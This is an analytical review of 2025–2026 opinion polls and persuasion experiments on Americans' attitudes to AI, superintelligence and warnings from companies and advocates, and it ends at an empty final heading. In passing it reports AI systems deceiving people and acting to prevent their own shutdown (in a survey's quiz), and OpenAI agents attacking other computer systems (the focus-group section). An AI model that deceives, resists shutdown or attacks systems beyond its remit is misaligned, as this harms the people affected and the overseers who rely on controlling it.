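The expectation that AI will reduce jobs is the best-supported rival explanation for the change in 2026, because repeated polls show that it rose. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, more than any other attitude it tracked. Gallup's figure rose from 73% to 79%, and Pew's from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. On this question too, Gallup found the largest rise among young people, from 62% to 75%.

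Expectations of job losses do not closely track the view that AI is harmful. In earlier years, Gallup had found that 75% of Americans expected AI to reduce jobs. That share had fallen only two points by 2025, while the share seeing AI as harmful had fallen nine points since 2023. Americans can evidently expect AI to take jobs without concluding that it does more harm than good. Polls also differ on whether young people are more pessimistic about jobs. Quinnipiac found Generation Z the most pessimistic, at 81%, whereas CBS News (2026) found in May that younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect losses.

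If jobs were the cause, few people were reacting to losses they had seen. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 74% said that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI, and 2% said it had happened to them. Most people must have been relying on what they had heard, which may have included Amodei's forecast.

His forecast doesn't seem to have raised workers' concern quickly. About a month after he made it, only 31% of American workers told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry, down from 48% in August 2024. By April 2026 the share had risen to 41%. Perhaps the warning took time to spread, or news of layoffs mattered more. The share of workers who feared for their own jobs or hours hardly changed in YouGov's surveys, from 35% in June 2025 to 36% the next spring. Quinnipiac, however, found that the share worried about their own job becoming obsolete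 rose from 21% to 30%.

Data centres are a newer grievance. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found Americans opposed to an AI data centre in their community by 65% to 24%. Of the opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so the poll can't show how many people objected because the centre would be used for AI. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the University of Chicago, reported that 72% of respondents in a 2025 poll were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reported that in 2026, 42% expected AI to have a bad effect on the country and 17% expected a good one. It described these results as coming amid a growing debate over data centres.

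None of these polls includes an earlier figure, so they can't show that opposition to data centres rose along with general unease. It very likely did, since many of the projects are recent. Data centres also make it harder to tell whether the companies' ambitions alarmed people, because the buildings are the part of those ambitions that voters can see in person. Someone who opposes a data centre because of their electricity bill is reacting to the pursuit of superintelligence, but may have no opinion about superintelligence itself.

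The evidence on children is more limited. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, and the share expecting harm in daily life rose by almost exactly the same amount. Worry about schools may have driven the wider change, or people who had come to dislike AI may have answered every question more negatively. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found 79% concerned about children's development, but the question was about technology in general, and slightly more people were concerned about misinformation and privacy.

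AI also improved a great deal, and in March 2026, 51% told Quinnipiac that it was developing faster than they had expected. By October, 64% thought it was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Gallup found that the share who thought AI was worse than humans had fallen since 2023 by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now rated AI as about equal to people. The share who thought it was better hardly changed, so there is little sign that ordinary Americans had come to see AI as superhuman.

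Using AI doesn't seem to be what turned people against it. In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly told YouGov it would be good for society and 27% said it would be bad, a much more positive view than that of the public as a whole. But between Quinnipiac's two spring polls, the share of people using AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% while opinion of AI got worse.

Not every measure of public unease rose as AI progress sped up. In September 2026, when Amodei was calling for a slowdown and rogue agents were all over the news, Quinnipiac asked again whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. 53% expected more harm, down from 55% in March.

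## One-off surveys on superintelligence and its builders

The repeated surveys mostly covered AI in general, but a few one-off polls of Americans covered machines that surpass people and the companies trying to build them. Most respondents did not want anyone to build superintelligence under current conditions, and they ranked company executives well below scientists as guides to AI safety. We cannot tell from these polls what led people to those views, and the best-known poll mentioned the companies' ambitions and the critics' warnings in the same short text.

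### The Future of Life Institute poll

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, paid for that poll. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and the institute promoted the results alongside its open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. Bryson Gillette used the term "superhuman AI" for superintelligence, defining it as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks".

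According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% of respondents thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. (Transformer disclosed that the institute is a donor to its publisher.)

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) combines these answers into a single 64% figure, but the two groups disagree about whether to build superintelligence at all. Someone in the 34% might be looking forward to it. Altman could have given the same answer as that group, since his June 2025 plan was to solve the alignment problem and then distribute superintelligence.

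The institute also said that only 5% supported "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", counting just the people who chose "as quickly as possible". The full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), also gives the share who would develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. Including them raises the figure to 16%. Their choice arguably better describes what the companies were doing, so 16% is a fairer estimate of support for the status quo.

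When respondents also judged several approaches to advanced AI one at a time, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. Yet 39% of daily AI users and 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development. Heavy regulation was the most popular approach among AI workers, so at least a few of them must have supported both. People often agree with incompatible proposals when asked about them separately, so the 73% and 64% are weaker evidence of firm support than they appear.

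### Reasons not to build it

Bryson Gillette asked whether each of six risks was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. It also gave respondents a quiz on what AI can already do, and compared people with high and low scores:

| Risk | All adults | High quiz score | Low quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becoming impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 52% |
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% | 79% | 48% |
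| Replacement of human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 49% |
| Concentration of power in whoever creates it | 65% | 75% | 48% |
| AI improving beyond human intervention | 64% | 75% | 52% |
| Transformation of human society and values | 61% | 66% | 50% |

The institute singled out "replacement" and "extinction" as the top reasons, but concentrated power tied with replacement and trailed extinction by only one point. On this evidence, people were about as worried by extinction, the advocates' best-known warning, as by concentrated power, which is closer to a complaint about the companies.

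The figures are so similar that respondents may have been expressing a general dislike of superhuman AI, whichever risk they were asked about. But about as many respondents saw good reasons to develop it. Solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason for 67%, and creating abundance was for 66%. Since 66% also called extinction a good reason not to develop it, at least 33% of respondents must have seen good reasons on both sides.

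People who scored higher on the quiz were more worried about AI, but this may not mean that learning about AI makes people more worried. The quiz counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and can act to prevent a shutdown. Safety advocates publicise both facts, so people who had listened to them would probably score higher and worry more. When people rated their own knowledge, the pattern reversed. Those who wanted superhuman AI developed under current conditions were unusually likely to call their knowledge advanced or expert.

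### What respondents read first

Before answering the questions about superhuman AI, respondents read a description of it. They read that companies including Meta and OpenAI "have stated that they intend to build Superhuman AI", and that many researchers thought the last step could take months or even weeks because AI systems could speed up their own improvement. They also read that proponents expected enormous benefits, "while critics warn of extreme risks".

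Every respondent read the whole text, so there is no comparison group. Some of the 30% may have objected because Meta was building the technology, and others because critics thought it dangerous. Many had probably made up their minds before the survey began. Bryson Gillette could have separated these effects by giving each quarter of the sample a different version: the definition alone, the definition with the sentence about companies, the definition with the sentence about critics, or the whole text. With 500 people in each group, a difference of more than about six points would probably not have been due to chance.

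Respondents also answered questions about "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled humans across many tasks. Only 17% thought nobody should ever develop it, compared with 30% for superintelligence. But the two descriptions also differed in other ways. The one for expert-level AI said that critics warned of "significant" risks instead of "extreme" ones, and that the companies were "actively working" on it. The 13-point difference could therefore reflect objections to machines surpassing humans, the stronger warning about superintelligence, or both.

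If the questionnaire followed the order of the published report, respondents had also rated a dozen risks, including extinction, before saying whether anyone should build superhuman AI. That would have made the dangers more vivid, though the survey also mentioned the benefits.

A year later, Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters, defining superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it. If companies did build it, 61% expected humans to keep little or no control. The question and the population had both changed since the 2025 poll, so the lower figure of 58% doesn't mean that opposition had fallen. But it is good evidence that majority opposition doesn't depend on the first poll's exact wording.

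### How likely people think catastrophe is

Other polls about catastrophe had no advocacy group as a sponsor, and their results vary even more. In a survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo on 23–27 October 2025, YouGov (2025) asked how likely five predictions about AI were to come true at some point. Fifty-three percent thought it likely that "AI will destroy humanity".

That figure is hard to take literally. In the same survey, only 47% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, fewer than said it was likely to destroy humanity. People could answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure" when asked about AI's effect, but had to choose between likely and unlikely when asked whether it would destroy humanity. Those with no firm opinion may have picked "somewhat likely", which 34% chose. Another 20% said "very likely".

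Respondents also tended to call any prediction likely. Sixty-three percent said AI was likely to become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, and 61% said it was likely never to surpass human intelligence. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents called both predictions likely, though the two are very hard to reconcile. A majority called each of the five predictions likely, and the smallest majority was for the destruction of humanity.

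In a later poll, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) found that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, about half the share in the earlier poll. The later poll ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026, after another half-year of AI progress and warnings, so fear seems unlikely to have halved. The wording may explain the gap, since "destroy humanity" is looser than "go extinct" and could include ruining society. Only 6% of the voters named AI among their two most important issues. Most people who expect extinction apparently don't let it influence their politics much, either because they think it is far off or because they haven't thought about it for long.

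For Politico's poll of September 2026, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought advanced AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity eventually, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate risk. These add up to 63%, reported in the news as "two-thirds". The total falls to 37% without those who chose "moderate", a word that could mean a 5% chance to one person and a 50% chance to another.

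The poll measured how big people thought the risk was, not how frightened they were, but Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took the larger number as a sign of terror. Jain's results suggest that a person can give a high estimate and then worry about something else.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of the university's September 2026 poll that Americans were "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm to others" than about future AI threatening humans (Quinnipiac University Poll).

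### Whether people like AI and how fast they want it

NBC News asked registered voters for their general opinion of AI between 27 February and 3 March 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 26% viewed it positively and 46% negatively, and that 57% thought its drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Fortune (2026) pointed out that a larger share, 52%, viewed the Democratic Party negatively.

In April, a Fox News poll found a much larger favourable share than NBC's, at 43%, and a larger unfavourable share, at 54%. Nearly everyone in the Fox poll took a side, while 28% of NBC's voters did not. Among those who took a side, 44% were positive in Fox's poll and 36% in NBC's, which narrows the gap between the polls from 17 points to eight.

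People respond more favorably when asked what AI might achieve. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% that it would make life worse, but 59% thought it would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". Altman and Zuckerberg have promised scientific breakthroughs, and this survey suggests that many people like such promises but dislike where they might lead.

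By the autumn of 2026, news outlets were widely reporting company leaders' own calls to slow down, and most people agreed with them. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) highlighted both results. Few people would call human control unimportant, so the answers on control are better evidence that people care about it than of how much they worry about losing it.

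Support for a halt depends on the alternatives offered. In Politico's poll, 48% chose to pause development because AI was already "good enough", and 31% preferred to continue. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Some of the people who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have settled for a slowdown if that had been an option.

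### Whom people trust

In the Future of Life Institute's poll, respondents trusted AI researchers at universities most for guidance on AI safety. International bodies, AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists also scored high. Executives and engineers at AI companies scored significantly lower, and one respondent in five trusted nobody.

The 15% of respondents who scored low on the quiz were an exception. They trusted company executives and engineers as much as researchers at universities and nonprofits, and they most often wanted the companies to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. Across the whole sample, the companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations.

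AI companies do better in surveys when the alternatives are politicians. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, and 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Eight in ten voters also wanted a careful approach to developing AI, so support for the industry may reflect doubt that Congress would do better rather than enthusiasm for AI.

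Distrust of the companies also predates the announcements of mid-2025. The institute's summary cites a Pew study from April 2025 in which 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

Low trust should make an executive's warning less persuasive, because listeners have to rely on his judgement. But it could make a statement of ambition more alarming, since people who distrust Zuckerberg may worry more about superintelligence if he is the one building it. University researchers have an advantage when they warn the public, but the most worried people were not especially inclined to listen to them. Among adults very concerned about AI's long-term impact, 30% trusted nobody on safety.

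### Whether people believe the executives

In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned the technology could kill humanity believed their own warnings, and 26% thought they were marketing their products. The interviews took place on 13–15 September 2026, days after Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman and Musk endorsed the idea. Landymore noted that an Anthropic researcher had also just resigned, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives".

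This question doesn't measure how many people the warnings persuaded, because someone can think a warning is sincere but mistaken. In Quinnipiac's poll that month, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If the two samples held similar views, at least about a quarter of Americans must have distrusted these leaders but thought their warnings were honest.

We found no comparable question about the companies' promises, so the nearest evidence is people's own forecasts. In the institute's poll, 49% expected superhuman AI within five years, which is close to what the companies were predicting. But these respondents had just read that companies intended to build it and that many researchers thought the last step could be quick. Three weeks later, YouGov polled people without such an introduction, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Many people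 probably had no settled opinion on whether the companies would succeed and were influenced by how the question was presented.

### Reasons in people's own words

Far fewer people mention catastrophe when the pollster doesn't raise it first. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* gives voters' reactions to AI in their own words. Only 10% said they were afraid of it or thought it dangerous, down from 16% in 2023. Threats to jobs came up in 5% of answers, and science-fiction fears and data centres in 1% each.

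In April 2026, YouGov's AI interviewer asked 1,184 Americans what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Everyday uses came up in 63% of the interviews, corporate responsibility and trust in 32%, work and the economy in 29% and long-term existential risk in 20%. The participants had volunteered to chat with an AI, so they don't represent the public, and the question steered them towards the companies. The existential risk category was also very broad. YouGov's example was a man who thought AI would have a bigger impact than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined, a prediction that someone optimistic about AI, such as Altman, might also make.

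Other published answers are about more immediate harms. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the AP-NORC poll, imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock and taking his job. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a father said ChatGPT had convinced his teenage daughter to hate her family. The institute did not formally code the answers but found dozens of negative comments and very few positive ones. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked about AI in war after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and a 27-year-old man replied that "OpenAI are traitors to humanity and Anthropic should get a medal". He was judging the companies by their dealings with the military, not by their pursuit of superintelligence.

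One woman over 55 came closer to objecting to the companies' ambitions. She told YouGov that she believed in AI and had seen its uses in medicine, but that it was growing so fast it would soon write its own code, and was already doing so. She did not want "the likes of Elon Musk and Altman" determining how her government should act or how she should live. Her answer combines a fear of self-improving machines with resentment of the men building them. A pollster could reasonably file it under either concern, and YouGov put it under governance.

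## Message tests and theories of persuasion

Opinion polls can show that people were worried, but not which words worried them. Theories of persuasion and risk perception give conflicting predictions about whether the companies' ambitions or other people's warnings will alarm the public more. Several groups of researchers have run experiments on messages about AI, and in most of them warnings of catastrophe made people somewhat more worried. But no published randomised experiment appears to have compared an advocate's warning with a company's statement that it intends to build superintelligence.

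### Speaking against one's own interest

People tend to believe a speaker who seems to be arguing against his own interest. The psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams demonstrated this in 1966 using an interview with a convicted criminal. He changed few readers' minds when he argued for weaker courts but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones, apparently because he had nothing to gain.

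This theory predicts that warnings from industry will be the most persuasive. An executive who says that his product could kill everyone seems to be risking customers and inviting regulation, so listeners have a reason to think he means it. Advocates take no such risk when they give the same warning, and a few may benefit from it because they have books to sell. A company's promise of abundance should be the least convincing, because the company profits if people believe it.

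But a statement of ambition expresses an intention as well as a promise. When Zuckerberg says that Meta is building superintelligence to help people achieve their goals, someone can dismiss the part about goals as advertising and still believe that Meta is building superintelligence. To a person who already thinks superintelligence is dangerous, the statement is in effect an admission that Meta is building something dangerous.

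Industry warnings carry no extra weight with listeners who think that warnings are good for business. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* contrasts AI executives with the tobacco executives of the 1950s, who responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Only about half of Americans in Politico's poll thought such warnings were sincere, so an executive's warning should carry extra weight with many people but not everyone.

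AI scientists who warn the public may have a credibility problem. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that people viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. This might make people less willing to listen to Bengio or Hinton, though people who already blame AI science for unintended consequences might also be more willing to believe warnings about further ones.

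### Risks that people cannot refuse

In the 1980s, the psychologist Paul Slovic showed that ordinary people judge a risk by much more than the number of deaths it is likely to cause. They dread risks that seem uncontrollable, involuntary, potentially catastrophic and unfairly distributed. They are also uneasy about risks that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both sets of traits. The more people dreaded a risk, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

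Superintelligence has nearly all of these features, but the three kinds of speech draw attention to different ones. Advocates and industry leaders who warn of extinction emphasise catastrophe. Statements of ambition make the risk seem involuntary and uncontrollable. When Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", he was describing something that would happen to readers whether they wanted it or not. News of nine-figure pay suggested that a few people would benefit while everyone shared the danger.

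Slovic's work therefore predicts that a company could alarm people without mentioning death, especially if they had already heard elsewhere that superintelligence might kill them. But he and his colleagues also found that people who hear about a technology's large benefits tend to judge it less risky. A reader of "The Gentle Singularity" might feel trapped by its first line and reassured by the rest. The theory allows both reactions but doesn't predict which would be stronger.

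### How a warning grows as it spreads

In 1988 the geographer Roger Kasperson, Slovic and several colleagues proposed that society can amplify a risk much as a radio amplifies a signal. Journalists, officials, campaigners and friends make a danger seem larger or smaller as they pass on news of it. Heavy coverage, dramatic language and open disagreement between experts usually make it seem larger, which is why a small accident can ruin an industry.

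On this account, a message's original words matter less than what other people do with them. The companies have an advantage because journalists report almost anything Altman or Zuckerberg writes. But they covered Meta's superintelligence lab largely as a story about pay, which probably spread the word "superintelligence" more than any sense of danger. An executive's warning should spread the most, because it gives journalists a famous speaker and a conflict in the same story, and an advocate's should spread the least unless someone famous repeats it.

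The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related process, the "availability cascade". People judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind. Each time someone repeats a claim, it becomes a little more plausible to those who hear it, and some of them repeat it too. Others go along because they don't want to look foolish or callous. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, stressed that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so a warning's popularity is weak evidence that it is right.

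Lichtenberg applied the idea to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic with a public warning in September 2026. His post drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in 48 hours. All three warnings came from departing safety researchers, so the kind of speaker can't explain why Coxon's post drew at least 16 times as many views as either of the others.

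Lichtenberg thought Coxon had better timing. Several polling organisations found that opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, so Coxon was addressing people who were already angry with the industry. Timing may be part of the explanation, but senior colleagues at Anthropic also publicly backed him, and AI had become much more capable since Leike's resignation. View counts also include people who scrolled past.

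If the cascade theory is right, the companies' boasts and the advocates' warnings may not have separate effects that can be added together. A warning that few people noticed in 2024 could have succeeded in 2026 because of what people had heard in between, including the companies' announcements.

### Do warnings of catastrophe make people more worried?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments on this question, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to see five headlines about existential risk, five about immediate harms, five about AI's benefits, or none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

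The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the shift was 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's four-point range. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the shift was 0.31 points, about 3% of the range, and was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

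People remained more worried about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they saw. Hoes and Gilardi also found no consistent sign that the existential headlines made immediate harms seem less important. This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's existing harms, at least over the few minutes a survey lasts.

Longer texts may be more persuasive. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 815 Americans to one of five packets of articles, each with a test of whether people had read attentively. One packet, which 97 people read, consisted of warnings about AI's dangers, including a comparison with nuclear weapons, and it shifted readers' views substantially.

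The other four packets explained AI neutrally, though two of them described it in human terms, such as by referring to how models "think". This wording made little or no difference. Altman's phrase "building a brain for the world" may therefore matter less than the plan it describes. Hou and colleagues caution that such language could still affect people who encounter it for years.

They chose frightening texts partly because of an earlier framing experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025. In May 2024, researchers gave about 3,000 Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, a matching one on its risks, or only a short definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care and other areas of life by 0.8 points, while the article on benefits raised them by only 0.4. The article on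 risks also increased support for federal regulation, and the article on benefits did not reduce it.

If this pattern holds more widely, a company needs about two promises to undo one warning. But the negative article was about everyday problems such as surveillance and schoolchildren who never learn to write, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of warnings about extinction. The positive article made readers like AI more, which is evidence against the idea that promises frighten people. However, it promised better medicine and teaching, not superintelligence.

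### Arguments, experts and an evening at Harvard

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a more casual test of individual arguments. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated the chance again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

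One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, though it was among the worst at raising their estimates. People's opinions of an argument are evidently a poor guide to whether it persuaded them, which is a reason to be careful with tests that ask people which message they found convincing.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. This looks bad for both advocates and industry leaders, who often cite what experts believe. However, a commenter on the post pointed out that the argument used 5% as an example of an expert estimate, while participants' initial estimates averaged 24%. Some participants may have lowered their estimates because they trusted the experts.

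In an early round with 40 people, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When it removed the counterarguments, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. Most experiments on AI warnings leave out any reply, but in public the companies and their supporters reply constantly. The warnings may therefore have smaller effects in ordinary life than in those experiments.

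Nate Soares got a better result at Harvard in March 2026, even though he faced counterarguments. He gave a 13-minute talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of about 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

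The evening was less persuasive than the change in the median answer suggests. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70% because attendees chose between seven ranges, and it moved up by one range.

The effect depended heavily on how much people already knew:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
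|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so having further to go doesn't explain why the newcomers moved more. This suggests that an advocate's warning works best the first time someone hears it. If so, advocates would have gained most in 2025 and 2026 from reaching new people, and little from repeating themselves to people who already knew the arguments. This is the opposite of what the cascade theory predicts.

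The Harvard survey is weak evidence about the general public. The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with that title, and 93% agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The survey had no comparison group, Soares was testing his own talk, and he and Kestin acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

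The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, reported a much larger shift. *AI X-risk in the news* describes surveys of people before and after they saw media items. Median concern among those who saw an item from the Economist rose by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The group thought that trusted outlets might be especially persuasive. But this survey also lacked a comparison group, and participants could easily have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. The randomised experiments, which are less vulnerable to this problem, mostly found smaller effects.

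### Warnings from the companies' own leaders

The only test that used warnings from company leaders was a series of focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on sessions in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In the first round, the script cited warnings of catastrophic risks from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason for people to worry about those risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

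The difference fits the partisan trend in the surveys, but the theory about speaking against one's own interest does not easily explain it, because all the groups heard the same executives make the same apparent sacrifice. Perhaps liberals were more impressed because they were already more suspicious of the companies. Someone who expects executives to hide the dangers of their products will be struck when they don't, while someone who broadly trusts business may suppose that they have the problem under control.

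For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked other computer systems. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded speculative a few weeks earlier now seemed real to both liberals and conservatives.

It is tempting to conclude that a real incident persuades people better than an executive does, and that may well be true. But the test can't establish it, for several reasons:

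- Engagious does not say how many people took part. Focus groups are usually small, so a few unusually receptive participants could have produced the difference.
- The script changed in other ways. The second version openly admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which participants liked much better.
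- The two rounds took place weeks apart, during a summer full of news about AI.
- People in a focus group hear each other's reactions, so one horrified participant can affect the rest.

The contrast between liberals and conservatives is somewhat more reliable, because both groups heard the same script in the same round. But Engagious did not separately test a warning from an advocate, so even if Altman failed to convince conservatives, Yudkowsky might have done no better.

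Engagious also found in the first round that participants, whether or not they were worried about catastrophe, supported all six of its proposed policies, such as making companies report dangerous incidents. A campaign can therefore persuade people to support regulation without frightening them about superintelligence, so growing support for regulation would not show that people had become more afraid of superintelligence.

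### Jobs and children against extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short warnings, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times on average. This method, known as maximum difference scaling, prevents people from calling every message important.

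Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why warnings of extinction are ineffective. People push away reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the test didn't check any of them. A simpler possibility is that some people believe in the danger and fear it, but doubt that a petition would help.

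The method also shows only how messages rank against each other. The extinction message could come last and still move people, just less than the jobs message did. The randomised headline experiments suggest that it does move them a little. The ranking also depends partly on how well the researchers wrote each message. One sentence about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real did so badly that it lowered the overall result for the mental health theme.

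None of the six themes was the companies' pursuit of superintelligence. The closest was inequality, which also did poorly. The jobs theme did well, which suggests that Amodei's forecast about white-collar work was better suited to rousing people than anyone's warning of extinction. He may have alarmed more people than Yudkowsky did because of his subject, not because he runs a company. Altman raised the same subject in a statement of ambition, predicting that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear.

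*UK Compass*, a British report based on a December 2025 survey by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, includes a dial test of five policy messages. The messages that did best named who was responsible, what would happen and what the remedy was. The report also found that describing regulation as reining in billionaires' power over technology was the only framing that appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK. A company that announces enormous plans under its chief executive's name gives campaigners someone to blame, whereas an abstract warning about future machines does not.

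### How people react to the promises

The nearest thing to a contest between the companies and their critics is a survey of almost 6,200 voters by the Institute for Family Studies, published in January 2026. They rated quotations about AI in random order without knowing who had said them. These are the national results:

| Speaker | What the quotation said | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
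| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must "cultivate moral discernment" | 60% | – |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and serves a rich elite | 44% | – |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | America must cut red tape to help its companies win | 35% | 21% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% | 31% |

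Altman's words came from "The Gentle Singularity", so the survey is a rare test of how ordinary people respond to a real statement of ambition. Twice as many agreed with the quotation as disagreed. But it was one of the essay's most cheerful passages and mentioned neither superintelligence nor a takeoff. The survey also included no warning of extinction, and it measured agreement rather than alarm. Agreement is a poor measure of alarm because people can agree with the Pope about moral discernment without being worried, or be very worried by a statement because they think it is true.

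Removing the names allowed a fair comparison of the words, but it also removed any effect of knowing who the speakers were. Some of the 38% might have changed their minds if they had learned that the optimist was selling the product.

People seem to become more sceptical when they hear promises at greater length. Engagious also played its focus groups a "techno-optimistic" script, and participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and economic growth. In *UK Compass*, hopeful messages that named nobody responsible and had no concrete plan scored well while people were listening but "collapsed on reflection". Altman's and Zuckerberg's essays are hopeful but offer few plans, so they might fare similarly.

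However, people can disbelieve these promises without being alarmed. Someone who doubts that AI will cure diseases may also doubt that it will surpass humans, and may feel safer as a result. The tests of promises found mild agreement, improved opinions or disbelief, depending on the text, and none found that a promise made people afraid. But researchers tested only the benefits that companies promise, not the plan to build something smarter than everyone, which Slovic's work predicts would cause dread.

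### The experiment nobody has run

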